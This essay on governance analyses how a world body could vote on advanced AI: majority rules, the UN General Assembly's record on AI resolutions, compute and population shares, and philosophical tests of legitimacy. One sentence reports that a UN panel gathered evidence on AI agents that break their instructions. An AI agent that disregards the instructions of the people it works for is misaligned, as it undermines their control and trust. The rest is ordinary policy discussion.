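# Representation schemes for world-level decisions about advanced AI

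## The decisions to be made and the parts of a voting scheme

Companies in two countries develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), but its effects reach people in every country. Some of the measures under discussion for the most advanced AI make sense only if they apply nearly everywhere. If one country caps the computing power used to train a model, the developer can move to another. If a few states agree on how to share the income from AI, the rest get nothing. A world-level decision is a decision about AI made in the name of all countries or all people, whether advisory or binding. Making one first requires a representation scheme, which is the set of rules for who votes, how much each vote counts and how large the majority must be.

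No existing body has an agreed right to make such decisions for everyone. The United Nations (UN) comes closest in membership. In July 2026 it convened all 193 member states in Geneva to discuss AI governance, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The dialogue could not bind anyone. The same month, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. By then, Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, had 24 signatories. The United States also disputes the UN's standing on AI. In February 2026 its delegate called the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the Geneva dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

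The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, describes national rules that contradict one another and finds no unified mechanism for managing risk. It also cites a 2025 count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that took no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count predates the Geneva meeting, so it probably overstates how many countries are now left out of the discussions, though perhaps not how many are left out of the decisions.

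### Four kinds of decision

Advice leaves every state free to do as it likes. The panel's report is one example. It set out evidence, including on AI agents that break their instructions, but the co-chairs declined to recommend any policy. A resolution urging states to test such agents before release would also be advice, though governments would have endorsed it.

Technical standards specify how to build or measure something. An example is a common procedure for testing whether a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, so that scores from different laboratories are comparable. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop on AI testing in July 2026 that built on its earlier benchmarking work.

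Binding limits forbid some actions or require others. A treaty might bar any developer from training a model above a set amount of computing power until outside inspectors had approved the plan. The burden would fall on the few states and companies that train models of that size, while the limit would protect everyone. American policy currently avoids binding limits. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for access to new models before release and, as Tanner and colleagues note, expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

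Dividing the benefits of AI means moving money, chips or access from some states to others. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Someone would have to decide which states pay into it, which may draw on it, and for what.

A scheme that suits one of these decisions may be quite wrong for another, because a state outvoted on advice can ignore the result, while a state outvoted on a binding limit may have to shut down an industry. The legal scholars Posner and Sykes distinguish two kinds of cost, which Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get enough states to agree, and exploitation costs are the losses that a majority can impose on the states it outvotes. Raising the required majority increases decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. For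 a testing standard that needs revision every few months, low decision costs matter most, so a simple majority looks reasonable. Exploitation costs are far higher for a binding limit, so the states that would bear them will ask for a stricter voting rule or more votes.

Dividing the benefits raises a further difficulty because some states pay and others receive. If every state has one vote and recipients outnumber payers, the recipients can decide how much the payers owe, whereas weighting votes by contribution can let the payers set the terms.

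Existing organisations roughly fit this picture. The international technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries adopted majority voting early because their remit was narrow and their delegates were often experts, who accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. Security organisations tend to require unanimity, and development banks weight votes by contribution. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, decides most substantive matters by a two-thirds majority that must also include a majority in each of several groups of states, but it requires unanimity for distributing benefits. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. All this comes from an informal literature review by Forethought, which also records how often a rule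 came out of one particular negotiation. The pattern is therefore some evidence that different decisions call for different rules, but only weak evidence about which rule would be best for AI.

A decision of one kind can also have the effect of another. Suppose a committee of experts adopts a safety test by simple majority, and a later treaty bars any model that fails it. The committee has then in effect set a binding limit under a voting rule that states accepted for a technical standard. Any scheme that requires different majorities for different kinds of decision therefore needs a way to classify each decision, and whoever does so has considerable power over the outcome.

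### The four parts of a scheme

Every representation scheme has to fix four things: who is represented, who casts the vote, how much the vote weighs, and what majority decides.

A voting scheme may represent states, people, or a narrower group such as the contributors to a fund. Those who cast the votes may be different from those they represent. In the General Assembly, a government's delegate votes for a whole country, including the citizens who opposed that government. At the World Bank, one director may act for several countries and cannot split their votes, so a government that disagrees with its director has no separate vote on the board.

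The effect of a member's voting weight depends on the majority required. The blocking share is the smallest share of votes that can stop a decision. It is half under a simple majority and just over a third under a two-thirds rule. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes by a measure of economic size and requires 85% for amendments to its founding agreement, so the blocking share is just above 15%. Only the United States has enough votes to veto an amendment alone. With the same share, it would have no veto under a simple majority.

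The UN General Assembly represents states. Each state has one vote, cast by its government's delegates, and decisions require a simple or two-thirds majority, depending on the subject.

The Security Council represents states too, but only fifteen at a time. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote and a decision takes nine. On anything other than procedure, any permanent member can defeat a proposal by voting no, so its blocking share is a single vote.

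Unlike the Assembly, the Council can make decisions that UN members have agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out. But the Council is responsible for international peace and security, so it could bind states on AI only by treating some part of AI development as a matter of peace and security. Even then, the United States or China could veto the decision, and companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

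### How the General Assembly votes

The United Nations' account of the Assembly's meeting on 12 February 2026 shows most of the Assembly's voting rules in use. The Assembly had two sets of appointments to make. In one, it appointed two members of the Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body, without a vote. The Assembly adopts a text by consensus in the same way, when no state asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state that dislikes a text may let it through to avoid standing alone, and afterwards nobody can tell how many states were in favour.

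The United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's position, on the appointment of the 40 members of the scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* let any representative request one. A single state can therefore end a consensus, but it cannot defeat the proposal this way. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

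Under the "present and voting" rule, only yes and no votes count towards the majority; abstentions and absences do not. The proposal thus won 117 of 119 votes, or 98%. But 72 of the 193 members cast no vote of any kind, and the 117 were only 61% of the membership. The proposal would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes. The safeguard against very thin majorities is a quorum, which requires a majority of members, currently 97, to be in the room for any decision. In principle, a resolution could still pass by one vote to none if the other 96 members present abstained. If the vote is tied, the Assembly votes again within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal.

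Article 18 of the United Nations Charter sets the majority needed in the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. "Important questions" require two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the article lists them: recommendations on peace and security, elections to the main UN councils, the admission, suspension and expulsion of members, the trusteeship system, and the budget. Everything else requires a simple majority. AI is not on the list, so the required majority may depend on how the sponsors frame a text. A recommendation about AI as a threat to international peace would need two-thirds, while one about AI and education would need only a simple majority. The Assembly can also add a new category of important questions by simple majority.

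Under Article 19, a state loses its vote when its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. At the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to bring their arrears below that threshold. Poor states are the most likely to reach this threshold for lack of money, though rich states can reach it by choosing not to pay.

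Finally, and most importantly for binding limits, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, under Articles 10 to 14. Even if all 193 members voted for a resolution against training models above a certain size, it would not bind them. The Assembly's decisions on its own budget and appointments do take effect within the organisation.

### Votes, people and computing power

How much a scheme changes depends on how much its weights differ from equal state votes. The table compares a state's share of Assembly votes with its share of the world's population and its share of the world's AI computing power (its compute share). Compute share serves here as a measurable stand-in for AI capability.

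| | Share of Assembly votes | Share of world population, 2026 | Compute share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | about 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17.0% | about 15% |
| India | 0.5% | 17.8% | unknown |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 2.9% | unknown |
| EU's 27 members together | 14.0% | about 5.4% | about 5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | about 0.0001% | unknown |

The population shares are based on *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition from the UN Population Division. Worldometer gives the 2026 figures for the four large countries, and *Most Populated Countries in the World 2026* covers the EU's members and Tuvalu. Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, although India has roughly 150,000 times as many people. The EU has no vote in the Assembly, and its members' votes, 14% of the total, form a bloc only when all 27 governments agree.

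The American and Chinese compute shares come from the United Nations panel's report and cover the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The panel took them from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The EU figure comes from the same paper's data, in which machines in the United States had about 17 times the computing power of those in the EU. The world outside the United States and China has 10%. If the EU has about half of that, India, Nigeria, Tuvalu and everyone else share the remaining 5% or so. Their separate shares are unknown.

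These figures are less certain than they look. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, though they thought the split between countries was broadly representative. Epoch AI, the research group that hosts the dataset, has since retired it. The largest uncertainty is about China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025.

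The computing power located in a country also does not necessarily add to that state's capability. Customers abroad can rent it through the cloud, and the machines' owner may have its headquarters in another country. Most of the hardware is also privately owned. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and it is not obvious that their purchases should earn the American government votes.

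Computing power also doesn't measure skill, data or control of the supply chain. Of the 107 notable AI models that the United Nations panel counted for 2025, American institutions produced 55% and Chinese ones 33%, a much narrower gap than in hardware. A single European company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the table doesn't count this in the EU's favour.

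Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI used customs records in October 2026 to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the American share of all computing power at about 60% in 2025 (IANS, *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power*, 2026). Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the shares of all computing capacity at 46% for the United States and 21% for China (Li, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, 2026).

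If votes were weighted by these shares, the differences between them would determine which countries could pass or block a decision alone. The United States could carry a two-thirds decision alone with 75% of the votes, but with 46% it would need a partner even for a simple majority. Under an 85% rule like the IMF's, China could veto a decision with a 21% share but not with 10%.

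## Tests for a claim to speak for humanity

Voting weights and majorities determine who wins a vote, but not whether the losers, or people who never had a vote, should accept the result as humanity's decision. That depends on three claims that people often confuse. A body speaks for humanity if its statements match what the world's people want, or at least what is in their interests. It has the right to decide for humanity if people ought to go along with its decisions even when they disagree. It is obeyed if people do go along, for whatever reason.

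A body can have a claim to speak for the world without the power to secure obedience, or the power without much of a claim. The General Assembly has some claim to speak for the world but cannot bind anyone, while the Security Council can bind states but has only fifteen members. The negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the early 1990s produced obedience on much weaker grounds. They ran by consensus, so every country had a veto. But the philosopher Christiano (2015) recounts in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* that the United States and the European Community, with about half of the world's economic output, threatened to leave the existing trade agreement and start a new one. Developing countries accepted rules they opposed, including rules on intellectual property, because they would otherwise have lost the gains of forty years of negotiation.

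Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. The belief helps a body secure obedience, but it can be mistaken.

### Six tests

Inclusion comes first, because a scheme cannot weigh the interests of people it leaves out. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) reviews the principle that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argued that a group cannot fairly vote on who belongs to it, because that vote would already need a list of voters. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, the principle seems to give everyone a say in nearly everything. That result is awkward for a town's parking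 rules, but much less so for a limit on AI systems whose failure could harm people in any country. A reviewer can check a scheme for inclusion by listing the people a decision could affect and looking for those on whose behalf nobody casts a vote. In the UN General Assembly, they include the people of Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Equal standing means that each person counts the same, whatever their country. Christiano argues from this principle against giving states equal votes, because states differ so much in size that the rule cannot treat individuals as equals. One can test a scheme by dividing each country's votes by its population and comparing the highest and lowest results, which in the UN General Assembly are those of Tuvalu and India.

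Authorisation means that the represented people chose their representative and can remove them. Christiano holds that a state's consent carries full weight only if the state is highly representative of its people. A scheme passes this test if whoever casts the vote is accountable, directly or through a government, to voters in an election that the people in power could lose.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have influence over a decision in proportion to their stake in it, rather than equal power. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, meaning how well their life goes. Strong feelings do not add to it. Equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they usually are in a national election. Checking a scheme means estimating the stakes in the specific decision and comparing them with how votes are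 allocated. Technical experts may persuade voters but get no extra votes for their expertise, because knowing how something works does not give them the right to represent other people's interests.

One test is whether a scheme protects outvoted minorities from the majority. Buchanan and Keohane hold that a legitimate institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. Applying this test means finding the worst decision that the smallest possible majority could impose, then looking for anything that would stop it, such as a blocking share, a court or a right to leave.

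Capacity is the ability to get decisions carried out. The test comes from Buchanan and Keohane's standard of comparative benefit, under which an institution has a weaker claim to rule if it cannot do the job used to justify it, or if a feasible alternative would do much better. Checking capacity involves listing who would have to change their behaviour and working out what would happen if they refused. For a cap on training large models, the list starts with two governments and a handful of companies.

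### The arithmetic of stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey support their principle with a short theorem. Let I_i(x) be how well person i fares under option x, and let f be a function that gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person gets a vote of weight |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, x beats y exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) over all people is greater than the sum of f(I_i(y)). This is because the votes for x add up to the total gain from choosing x over y, as measured by f, and the votes against add up to the total loss.

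Suppose that 60 people would each gain one unit from a proposal and 40 would each lose three, with f already applied. A simple majority vote passes it by 60 to 40, but the weighted vote rejects it by 120 to 60.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that outsiders often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option that person prefers. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes well enough to set the weights would already know the best option and would not need a vote. It is plausible for AI, since a ban on chip exports obviously matters a great deal to a country that imports all its chips. But governments would have strong reasons to exaggerate their stakes, and the theorem does not specify who should measure them. The weights also change with every pair of options, so a fixed table of votes can at best approximate them.

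In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative from Goodin and Tanasoca that avoids some of these problems. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they choose. A government that cares mostly about access to chips could save its votes for that and skip the ballot on testing standards. No one has to measure its stake, and total voting power stays equal. But people who are badly affected by every decision have to divide their votes among all of them, which leaves fewer for each.

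### Where a right to decide could come from

International law has traditionally relied on the consent of states, and Christiano defends a qualified version of this test. States remain by far the most important means of making large political bodies accountable to people, so a global rule that bypassed them would, for now, be accountable to almost nobody. Christiano also thinks that majority voting across borders threatens societies that have built working legal systems over centuries. If China and Vietnam settled a treaty by a joint majority of their citizens, every person would count equally, but Vietnam would have almost no control over its own laws. Giving the two peoples equal total voting weight would abandon equality between persons and put China's legal system at risk as well.

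In this account, a state's right to refuse consent has limits. Some aims, including international security and avoiding environmental catastrophe, are morally mandatory, and a state that stays out of a treaty needed to achieve them owes other states an explanation. The explanation need not be correct, but it must not defy the vast majority of scientific opinion or amount to free-riding. A state also may not wreck a workable scheme by holding out for a different one. If it has no acceptable explanation, other states may pressure it and, in some cases, coerce it. Christiano's list of aims does not include AI, though a catastrophic risk from AI would arguably count as a matter of international security. Experts disagree more about AI risk than about whether the climate is warming, so fewer refusals to join an AI treaty would be plainly irrational.

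Another of Christiano's arguments for consent is that nobody knows how to solve these problems and separate groups of states can try different solutions. This argument looks weaker for AI if one failed experiment could harm everyone.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think state consent is enough. Many states violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. Even a democracy may not consent voluntarily if it is a weak state and staying out would be ruinous, as the WTO case suggests. The chain of delegation from a citizen's vote to an international official's decision is also so long that popular control may become nominal.

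Their own "Complex Standard" presumes that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution should also respect basic rights, deliver benefits that people could not otherwise get, and broadly keep to its own procedures and goals. It must give outsiders enough information to check all this and to argue for changing its aims. These are mostly matters of degree, and an institution that does better on them has a stronger claim. Outsiders need not uncover every failing, because they can draw conclusions from a refusal to allow scrutiny, as a buyer can when the seller of a used car forbids a mechanic's inspection. The same reasoning would apply to an AI regulator that refused to publish its grounds for approving a model, but the inference would be less safe because some secrecy about dangerous capabilities would be justified.

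In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He saw such organisations as systems of bargaining between bureaucracies. Citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in their own democracies, he argued, and have even less control over international officials, who are several steps further away.

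Buchanan and Keohane accept much of this. They find no global public that regularly discusses what it sees as its common business, and no political structure through which such a public could exercise control. They conclude that democracy is the wrong standard for global institutions at present, and that their own standard can serve some of the same values without it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, by contrast, think the stakes principle calls for some kind of world government because many issues now have worldwide consequences. In Christiano's model, individuals pass authority to their states, which pass it on to international bodies. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, objects that this reliance on national governments understates how far international legitimacy should constrain national democracies.

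Erman and Furendal argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022) that much of the debate judges AI governance by whether it leads to good outcomes and neglects how decisions are made. They conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks properties that political legitimacy requires. If they are right, an expert committee that set excellent safety limits would pass the capacity test and still have no right to impose them. That seems correct for binding limits, but Buchanan and Keohane's less demanding standard is probably enough for advice, which any state can ignore.

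### When one country hosts most of the computing power

The tests can conflict. Suppose the world votes on a binding treaty that requires outside inspection before anyone trains a very large AI model. If every person counts equally, Americans get 4.2% of the votes, although their country hosts about 75% of the known AI computing power. The US government would object that American industry bears most of the cost, and the stakes principle appears to support that objection.

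How much extra weight the principle gives Americans depends on how much more they have at stake. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if the treaty matters k times as much to the average American as to the average person elsewhere, the American share of the votes is 4.2k / (4.2k + 95.8). That share reaches a third, roughly enough to block a two-thirds decision, when k is about 11. It reaches 75%, the American share under a scheme that weights votes by computing power, when k is about 68.

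A figure of 68 is hard to believe. The owners and staff of a few companies would bear most of the lost profits, and a measure that gives priority to the badly off gives less weight to losses by the rich. If the treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, people everywhere have their lives at stake. A figure of 11 is easier to imagine for a decision that has little effect on safety, such as a tax on data centres.

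Computing power is a poor measure of how much a country has at stake, but a better measure of its capacity to make a treaty work, since a treaty achieves little if the United States ignores it. Christiano describes a similar problem in trade, where parties with less to lose if negotiations fail tend to have more bargaining power because they can hold out for longer. Extra votes for the United States would therefore be mostly a way to secure its participation. They may be worth granting for that reason, but the designers of a scheme should not present them as something that Americans are owed.

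### Governments that their people cannot remove

In every existing world body with real authority, governments cast the votes, so authorisation depends on what kind of governments they are. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74% of the world's people, or 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, using ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts.

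The share of votes cast by unauthorised governments depends on which governments count as unauthorised. Electoral autocracies, with 46% of the world's people, hold multiparty elections that fall well short of free and fair. Closed autocracies, such as China, hold no meaningful multiparty elections. India is an electoral autocracy in this classification, and it is so large that its category alone changes the world total substantially. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the drop. The table shows the unauthorised governments' share of the votes under three readings, if every country in the V-Dem count took part.

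| Governments treated as unauthorised | One vote per country | Votes weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| All autocracies | 51% | 74% |
| All autocracies except India | 51% | about 56% |
| Closed autocracies only | 20% | 28% |

Nord and colleagues also mark 21 countries as too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to classify with confidence. Indonesia and Mexico, which together have about 5% of the world's people, fall just on the autocratic side.

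Weighting by population thus greatly improves equal standing but makes authorisation worse. Autocracies would hold enough votes for a two-thirds majority if India is counted as one, and a simple majority if it is not. This would matter less if they rarely voted together, and governments as different as China's and India's would often disagree. But even then, most of the votes would come from governments that their people cannot reliably remove. Such a vote is good evidence of what governments want but weaker evidence of what their people want, so it is a weaker basis for speaking in the people's name.

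Excluding autocracies would leave three quarters of humanity without anyone to vote on their behalf, which fails the inclusion test. Buchanan and Keohane add that democracies tend to be richer and answer to their own citizens, so a club of democracies might neglect the world's poorest. Surveys can reach people without going through their governments, as surveys about a world parliament have done, but they do not give people a representative they can dismiss. Democracies also do not reliably build more democratic bodies. Forethought cites a dataset of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which the founders' level of democracy had no significant effect on the voting rule they chose.

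### People who do not exist yet

Future generations can neither choose a representative nor remove one, so no scheme can pass the authorisation test for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the interests of future generations should still count. They say trustees should act for people who cannot represent themselves, and the right trustee is whoever is most likely to get those people's interests right. For future generations, they favour the electorate as a whole over any special group such as parents. They argue that designing institutions on the assumption that childless people do not care about the future would be insulting and might make the assumption true.

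If votes were strictly proportional to stakes, trustees for future people could outvote the living. At about 130 million births a year, the people born in the next century will outnumber everyone alive today. If each of them had the same stake in a decision about AI as a living person, their trustees would hold more than half of all votes and be accountable to no one.

Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. One reason is that any large policy changes who meets whom and which children are born. The people who live under its results would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. This may defend the principle, but it offers little reassurance if a decision could leave no future people at all, or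 leave them all in misery.

A trustee could still have the right to speak, demand a published assessment of long-term effects, or delay a vote. A scheme could require a larger majority for anything irreversible, such as permanently handing a public function to AI systems, and make other decisions expire unless members renew them. Expiry dates probably help the most, because they leave later voters free to decide for themselves.

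### What people inside international bodies think

People are more likely to obey a body if they believe it has the right to decide. In *Who performs better?*, Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) used a new survey to compare ratings of how effectively 49 international organisations solve problems and how legitimate their outputs are, and tested which features of an organisation went with higher ratings. Forethought, which summarises the results, says the respondents worked in international organisations.

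Organisations with deliberative diplomatic practices, in which delegates try to persuade one another with reasons, were rated higher on both legitimacy and problem-solving. Regional organisations were also rated higher on both than global ones, which is discouraging for a world body on AI. Organisations that gave non-state groups access were seen as more legitimate, and those with an autonomous secretariat were seen as better at solving problems. Organisations that decided by consensus were rated lower on problem-solving, and Forethought lists no offsetting gain in legitimacy.

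These are correlations across 49 organisations, and insiders may judge the organisations more favourably than the public does. But Buchanan and Keohane also recommend access for outside groups on moral grounds, and a new AI body could offer it under almost any distribution of votes.

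## One vote for each state: the General Assembly's record on AI

The simplest voting scheme gives each state one vote. An AI body using this scheme would need little more than a list of members, a check on each delegate's credentials, a quorum and a majority rule. The UN General Assembly has long had all of these, and it has used them on AI since March 2024. Its record shows how the scheme works on this subject, whereas we can only calculate how most rival schemes would work.

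### What speaks for equal votes

Article 2 of the UN Charter makes the sovereign equality of the UN's members a founding principle, meaning that no state has legal authority over another, however much larger it is. This principle supports equal votes less strongly than it seems to, since the members of the IMF are equally sovereign and accepted unequal votes when they joined. Sovereignty clearly supports a right to stay out of an agreement, but a state can have that right whatever the size of its vote.

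The breadth of the Assembly's membership is a better argument. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven states had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills 2026) repeats the figure of 118 but wrongly implies that only seven states had joined any of the initiatives. The remaining 68 states had joined between one and six.

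The finding concerns membership, not influence, and some of the initiatives came from clubs, such as the G7, that most states could not have joined. Still, it explains much of the Assembly's appeal. The 118 states belonged to none of the seven initiatives, but in the Assembly they would form a simple majority by themselves and be only 11 votes short of two-thirds of the membership.

Equal votes also give small states some protection. Under almost any weighting by size, most of them would have so few votes that nobody would need to bargain with them. With an equal vote, they can trade support with one another and with larger states.

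A smaller advantage is that the scheme requires no measurement. A body that weighted votes by computing power would first have to agree on whose estimates to use. With equal votes, it would only have to agree on which states exist, though even that is not always easy.

### The arithmetic against them

The table shows what the smallest UN members by population could do if they voted together. The populations are mid-2023 estimates from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, still the UN Population Division's latest. The shares have changed very little since 2023.

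| Smallest members | What they could do together | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Pass a simple-majority decision when only 97 members attend and all vote | 30 million | 0.4% |
| 65 | Block a two-thirds decision when all 193 vote | 76 million | 0.9% |
| 97 | Pass a simple-majority decision when all 193 vote | 278 million | 3.4% |
| 129 | Pass a two-thirds decision when all 193 vote | 703 million | 8.7% |

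Raising the majority from a half to two-thirds does not help much. It increases the share of humanity needed to pass a decision from 3.4% to 8.7%, but it also gives a veto to states with less than 1% of the world's people. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 52% of humanity, yet they could all vote the same way and lose by 186 to 7.

These are worst cases, and the Assembly's votes on AI do not resemble them. When an Assembly committee split over a Russian draft on AI governance in November 2026, Belarus and Nicaragua were among the co-sponsors, while Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against it. All five are among the smallest 97 members. Small states disagree about AI for much the same reasons as large ones, and there is no sign of a small-state bloc. It seems more likely that a majority of states will occasionally outvote a majority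 of people without anyone planning it. The Assembly publishes its results only by state, so nobody would notice unless they added up the populations.

### People for whom nobody votes

Taiwan has 23 million people, a larger population than 135 of the UN's members, but it has no vote in the General Assembly. In 1971 the Assembly transferred China's seat to the government in Beijing, and the UN lists the island as a province of China in its population tables. On paper, Beijing's delegate represents the Taiwanese, who have no part in choosing the government that instructs the delegate.

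Taiwan has only about 0.3% of humanity, and adding Palestine (which can speak in the Assembly but not vote), Kosovo and Western Sahara brings the total to about 0.4%. Taiwan's omission matters much more for decisions about AI because of its chip factories. A treaty that limited the training of large models by controlling the supply of chips would rely on Taiwan's authorities to apply it, but under the Assembly's membership rules they would have had no say in its terms.

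A new AI body could avoid this by defining membership much as the World Trade Organization does. The WTO admits customs territories as well as states, and Taiwan has belonged to it since 2002 under a name that avoids the question of statehood. China would probably resist, and it might well refuse to join unless Taiwan was excluded. If it did, the founders would have to choose between Taiwan, which makes the chips, and China, which has the second-largest stock of computing power.

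### Aid and votes

When every vote counts the same, the votes of small, poor states are the cheapest to influence. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008), in *Does US aid buy UN General Assembly votes?*, used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 to test whether American aid affected how often recipients voted with the United States. They found strong evidence that it did, mainly through general budget support and untied grants, which leave governments the most freedom over how to spend the money. They found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors.

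The main problem with this kind of evidence is that donors also reward governments that already agree with them. They may well give these governments the most flexible aid too, so the difference between kinds of aid does not fully remove the doubt. The data also end before China became a large lender and donor.

Access to chips, training or cloud computing could influence votes on AI as budget support influenced votes in those decades. According to Mills, China already offers developing countries AI training and technical resources under a capacity-building plan. This doesn't show that China has bought any votes, and helping poorer countries use AI is a reasonable aim in its own right. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing how states voted on AI before and after they signed deals for computing power, then checking whether votes changed similarly in states that signed no deal.

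### From consensus to recorded votes

The table lists the main decisions on AI since 2024. Much of the Assembly's work happens in committees on which all 193 members sit. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic development. The full Assembly, or plenary, then votes on what they approve.

| Date | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, led by the United States | Consensus |
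| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on international cooperation, led by China | Consensus |
| Autumn 2024 | Draft on military AI, later resolution 79/239 | 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions, in the First Committee |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the scientific panel and the global dialogue | Consensus |
| Late 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI, and 80/23 on AI in the command of nuclear weapons | Recorded votes, with the United States against both |
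| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | 79 to 57 in the Second Committee; reports of the abstentions differ |

The first two resolutions came from rivals, the United States and China, and each supported the other's. Resolution 78/265 promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and stresses respect for human rights (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. Just over three months later, the Assembly adopted a Chinese text calling for an open and "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. The South China Morning Post reported that more than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

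The United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China when it co-sponsored the resolution, and it continued to do so. Whatever the American delegates took "non-discriminatory" to mean, co-sponsoring evidently did not commit them to changing that policy. A state gives up little by agreeing to a non-binding text, so broad agreement on one is weak evidence about what states would accept in a treaty.

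Military AI went to a vote from the start. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that only North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 draft in the First Committee. Votes are routine in that committee, so a request for one means less there than elsewhere. In 2025, the committee put 49 of its 63 proposals to a recorded vote (United Nations, 2025).

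The United States supported the 2024 text but voted against a similar one a year later, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation warned of a path towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States has most of the world's known AI computing power, but its vote counted the same as Burundi's, so anyone who read only the totals could have missed that it had changed sides.

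### What a consensus proves

Resolution 79/325 set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025. No state asked for a vote. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a signal that the UN was still relevant. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a caucus of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should take this as giving up its priorities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports both statements. It also reports that the United States demanded a recorded vote at that meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The text passed 114 to 1, with the United States opposed.

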